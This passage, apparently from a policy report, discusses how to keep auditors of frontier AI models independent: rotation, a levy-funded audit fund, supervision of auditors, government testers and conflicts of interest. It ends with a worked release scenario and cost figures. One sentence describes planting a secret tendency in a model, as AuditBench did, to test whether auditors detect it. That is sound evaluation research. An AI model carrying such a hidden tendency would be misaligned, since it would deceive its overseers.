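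Rotation requires a company to change its auditor after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie propose it for AI assessors and note that listed companies in the United Kingdom already have to do it. Rotation reduces familiarity between the auditor and the company, and it lowers the expected cost of an honest report. In the invented example of the skipped safety test, honesty cost the auditor $4 million on average, while softening the finding cost $1.5 million. If the auditor had to leave after one more year and expected only $2 million from that year, the same 40 per cent chance of losing the work would cost $800,000, making honesty the cheaper choice. The next auditor might also discover the softened finding, which would make softening riskier.

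Rotating auditors works better with a ban on consulting for the developer that continues for a year or two after the audit ends. Without the ban, an auditor in its last year might hope to sell the developer consulting services afterwards.

The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. Accounting researchers disagree about whether long relationships make audits worse, partly because a new auditor knows less about the client and can miss more. In factory inspections, teams with a returning auditor reported only 4 per cent fewer violations. Gujarat's old rules required rotation every three years, but each plant could choose another lenient firm.

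Rotating audit firms would also waste knowledge in frontier AI, where an evaluator may spend months learning how one developer trains and monitors its models. If only three firms can do the work, each developer would soon run out of new ones. Changing only the lead auditor every few years would preserve most of that knowledge, but the firm would still have an incentive to keep the client.

### Who could choose and pay instead?

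None of these reforms stops a developer from choosing its auditor. A law can take away that choice and still make the developer pay for the audit. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The authority can appoint the expert itself, and the firm pays whether or not it does. American drug companies have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992, but they don't choose the reviewers.

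The Gujarat experiment is still the best evidence for no longer letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors instead. Frontier developers would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they calculated that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest contribution would cover several AAL-2 audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum could start it without a new law. However, a company could stop paying after a bad report. The Forum also represents the developers, so it should have no say in which assessors audit which companies.

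In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. An industry fee would pay for the system and help new audit firms enter the market. The fee would be opt-in, which should make the plan easier for Congress to pass. But companies that expect a good report are the most likely to opt in, and a developer with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers gave it a reason to join.

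Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. A fund administrator would collect the fees and invite qualified auditors to submit bids that include an evaluation plan. The administrator would first reject bidders without the necessary expertise or security, then compare the remaining bids on price. A company could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the auditor as it completed agreed stages of the work. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward a particular conclusion.

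This plan is the most complete of the three and would most fully separate auditors' pay from the companies they audit, but it would need a law and several new institutions. All four authors work at organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from such a fund, although their main argument agrees with the evidence from Gujarat. The plan omits a useful part of the Gujarat experiment, a bonus for accuracy. An administrator could pay this bonus when a second team can repeat an auditor's results.

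Money collected in advance can also partly protect an outside body's independence. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company to top up the trust, a problem that a levy set by law would avoid.

Insurers could also pay for audits. They cover the losses, so they want to know the real risk, and they could charge less to developers that do well in an audit. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of insurance combined with inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV. However, an origin in insurance does not guarantee that a certifier stays reliable, since TÜV Rheinland, one of the later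 TÜVs, certified PIP.

Insurance also suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for an audit of the risks of common, moderate losses, but much less reason to investigate the worst case. Some insurers have begun trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies altogether.

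### Who would check the auditors?

An auditor that no longer answers to the developer may still be careless or incompetent. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created an outside supervisor for the auditors of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It sets standards for these auditors, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Listed companies and securities brokers must pay a fee to fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its budget.

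Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors. It would approve each firm for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to test AI tutors for classrooms would need separate approval to test a model's hacking ability. It would review a random sample of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the auditor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. The body would bar auditors with serious or repeated failures from new assignments. California's planned register of auditors would do much less.

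The supervisor could also test auditors with problems whose answers it already knows. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests, and suggest hiding some test cases in evaluators' routine work. For AI, a supervisor could plant a secret tendency in a model, as *AuditBench* did, and see which audit firms find it. This would measure skill more directly than a certificate does, but it would not show whether an auditor who found a fault in a real client's model would report it.

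AI auditing has few of the agreed methods that accreditation needs. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. More than two-thirds of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor. Setting detailed accreditation rules now might force everyone to use a poor method. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore begin with what an accreditor can already check, such as expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and add approved methods later.

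The PCAOB also shows the limits of supervision. More than 20 years after Enron, its inspectors have repeatedly found inattention to detail and box-ticking. The companies it covers still choose and pay their auditors, so supervision makes a bad audit riskier for auditors but doesn't remove their reason to please the client.

### Would government testers be more independent?

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and a law could give it access that no private auditor can demand. It can also work with secret information about weapons, but it answers to politicians. PBS News describes the US testing centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff report informally to the White House. This gives officials an opportunity to reward a friendly company or punish a critic, even if no result has changed.

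Secrecy makes such influence hard to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over how little the government had revealed about its tests of frontier models. The government then released 132 pages to Protect Democracy, the group that had requested the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". A private auditor under a good contract might publish more.

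The Federation of American Scientists expects political influence over American agencies to grow. It says two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode agencies' neutrality and expertise. It concludes that government should supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. This is reasonable, but the clearinghouse it proposes would be a federal body and could come under the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues note that the supervisor could instead be a body outside government, which could escape political shifts and limits on pay.

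Pay matters because government institutes compete with AI companies for staff. An agency that cannot hire enough experts may end up relying on the company it oversees. American aviation regulators delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Some of the Boeing employees who did the checking were supposed to represent the regulator, and in internal surveys 39 per cent reported undue pressure from managers.

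Using both private auditors and public bodies is safer than relying on either alone, provided that neither can edit the other's report. Private auditors can more easily hire scarce specialists and publish what they find, while public bodies can more easily compel access to a system and stop its release.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The main objection to these reforms is that they would exclude most of the few qualified people. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and say developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. The companies have an interest in saying so, but many people did learn how frontier models work by building them. Some former employees also cannot sell their shares quickly because the company they worked for is not publicly traded.

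Suppose 60 people in the world can judge whether a model could carry out AI research by itself, but 24 of them own shares in a frontier developer and another 18 worked for one in the past two years. A rule that barred anyone with a tie to the industry would leave 18 people, some of whom would be busy or unwilling. The draft Great American AI Act comes close to such a rule for audit firms because it would require them to be independent of the whole AI industry.

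A narrower rule, excluding only people with a tie to the developer under audit, would lose far fewer. If 12 of the 60 have such a tie, 48 could still work on the audit. Those with shares in a rival would also need watching, because they might gain from a harsh report. The problem would be worse under an idea from Elon Musk, reported by Curi, that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise, but each would have a reason to find fault, which is why the EU's rules for notified bodies require independence from competitors.

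People with a conflict of interest can also take limited roles. Someone who recently left the developer could explain how its monitoring works and run a specified test, while a lead auditor without such ties chose the tests and wrote the conclusion. The report would disclose the former employee's shares and previous job. This keeps most of the expertise, but it works only if the lead auditor knows enough to disagree. Because the lead might otherwise just accept the former employee's findings, someone without a conflict should repeat the most important results.

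Disclosure and limited roles help less when nearly everyone in the field shares the same background. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that evaluators and developers' staff have friends in common and similar ideas about which risks matter. Recruiting people from universities, security firms and the fields where AI is used would help ease the shortage of auditors and broaden the field's outlook. A doctor or a civil engineer may need months of training before they are useful on a frontier audit, so this would not produce many auditors in the first year. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Rushing to license anyone available could have that result.

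### Combining the reforms for one release

Suppose a law requires each of six frontier developers to pay $10 million a year into an audit fund. One of them plans to release a new model and tells the fund's administrator ten weeks in advance. Three audit firms submit adequate plans, and the administrator picks one at random. The firm has not sold the developer any advice in the past two years, and it will receive a fixed fee whatever it concludes.

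The audit firm sends eight people, led by an auditor who owns no shares in any AI developer. Two specialists on the team worked for the developer until last year, so the lead chooses which tests they run, and a colleague with no ties to the developer repeats the main ones. The team has 20 working days with the final version of the model, uses AI tools from another company and checks the developer's tamper-evident records. Government testers examine whether the model could help with weapons, using secret information that the firm may not see.

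On the sixth day, the developer refuses to hand over records of its internal monitoring. An arbitrator has three days to decide whether the auditor needs them and rules that it does. If the developer still refused, the auditor would report insufficient evidence. The developer and the supervisor later receive the draft report at the same time, so the supervisor can see what changes after the developer comments. The supervisor gets the unredacted final report, and the arbitrator decides what the public version may leave out.

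A regulator then has ten working days to allow the release, allow it with conditions or stop it. The auditor supplies the evidence and does not make the decision. The supervisor also selects one audit in five at random, after the first firm has reported, and has a second firm repeat it.

| Tie | What the arrangement changes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and selection | The fund pays a fixed fee and assigns the auditor by lot | The auditor wants to stay on the fund's list |
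| Access | The auditor has a legal right to evidence, with quick arbitration | The developer runs the servers and knows what to ask for |
| Evidence and tools | Protected records; AI tools from another company | Records can be false from the start; different models can share blind spots |
| Former jobs and shares | Conflicted staff have limited roles, and others repeat their tests | Friendships, shared beliefs and hopes of a future job |
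| Publication | The arbitrator controls redactions | The public still cannot check the secret evidence |
| Politics | The auditor, fund and regulator are separate | Politicians can change the levy or put pressure on the regulator |

The fund could probably afford this. If each of the six developers released a model every two months, there would be 36 releases a year. At $1 million each, the audits would cost $36 million, and about seven repeat audits would cost another $7 million. That would leave $17 million for the supervisor, the arbitrator and training.

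Staff would be harder to find. If each audit or repeat took eight people eight weeks, the system would need about 60 people working full-time. That is a large share of the few hundred who now work on independent safety evaluation, many of whom have the wrong speciality or a tie to one of the six developers. The fund could reserve full audits for models that are clearly more capable or have new safeguards, and give minor updates a shorter set of repeat tests. If half the releases were minor and each took a quarter of the work, the system would need about 37 people. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which releases were minor.
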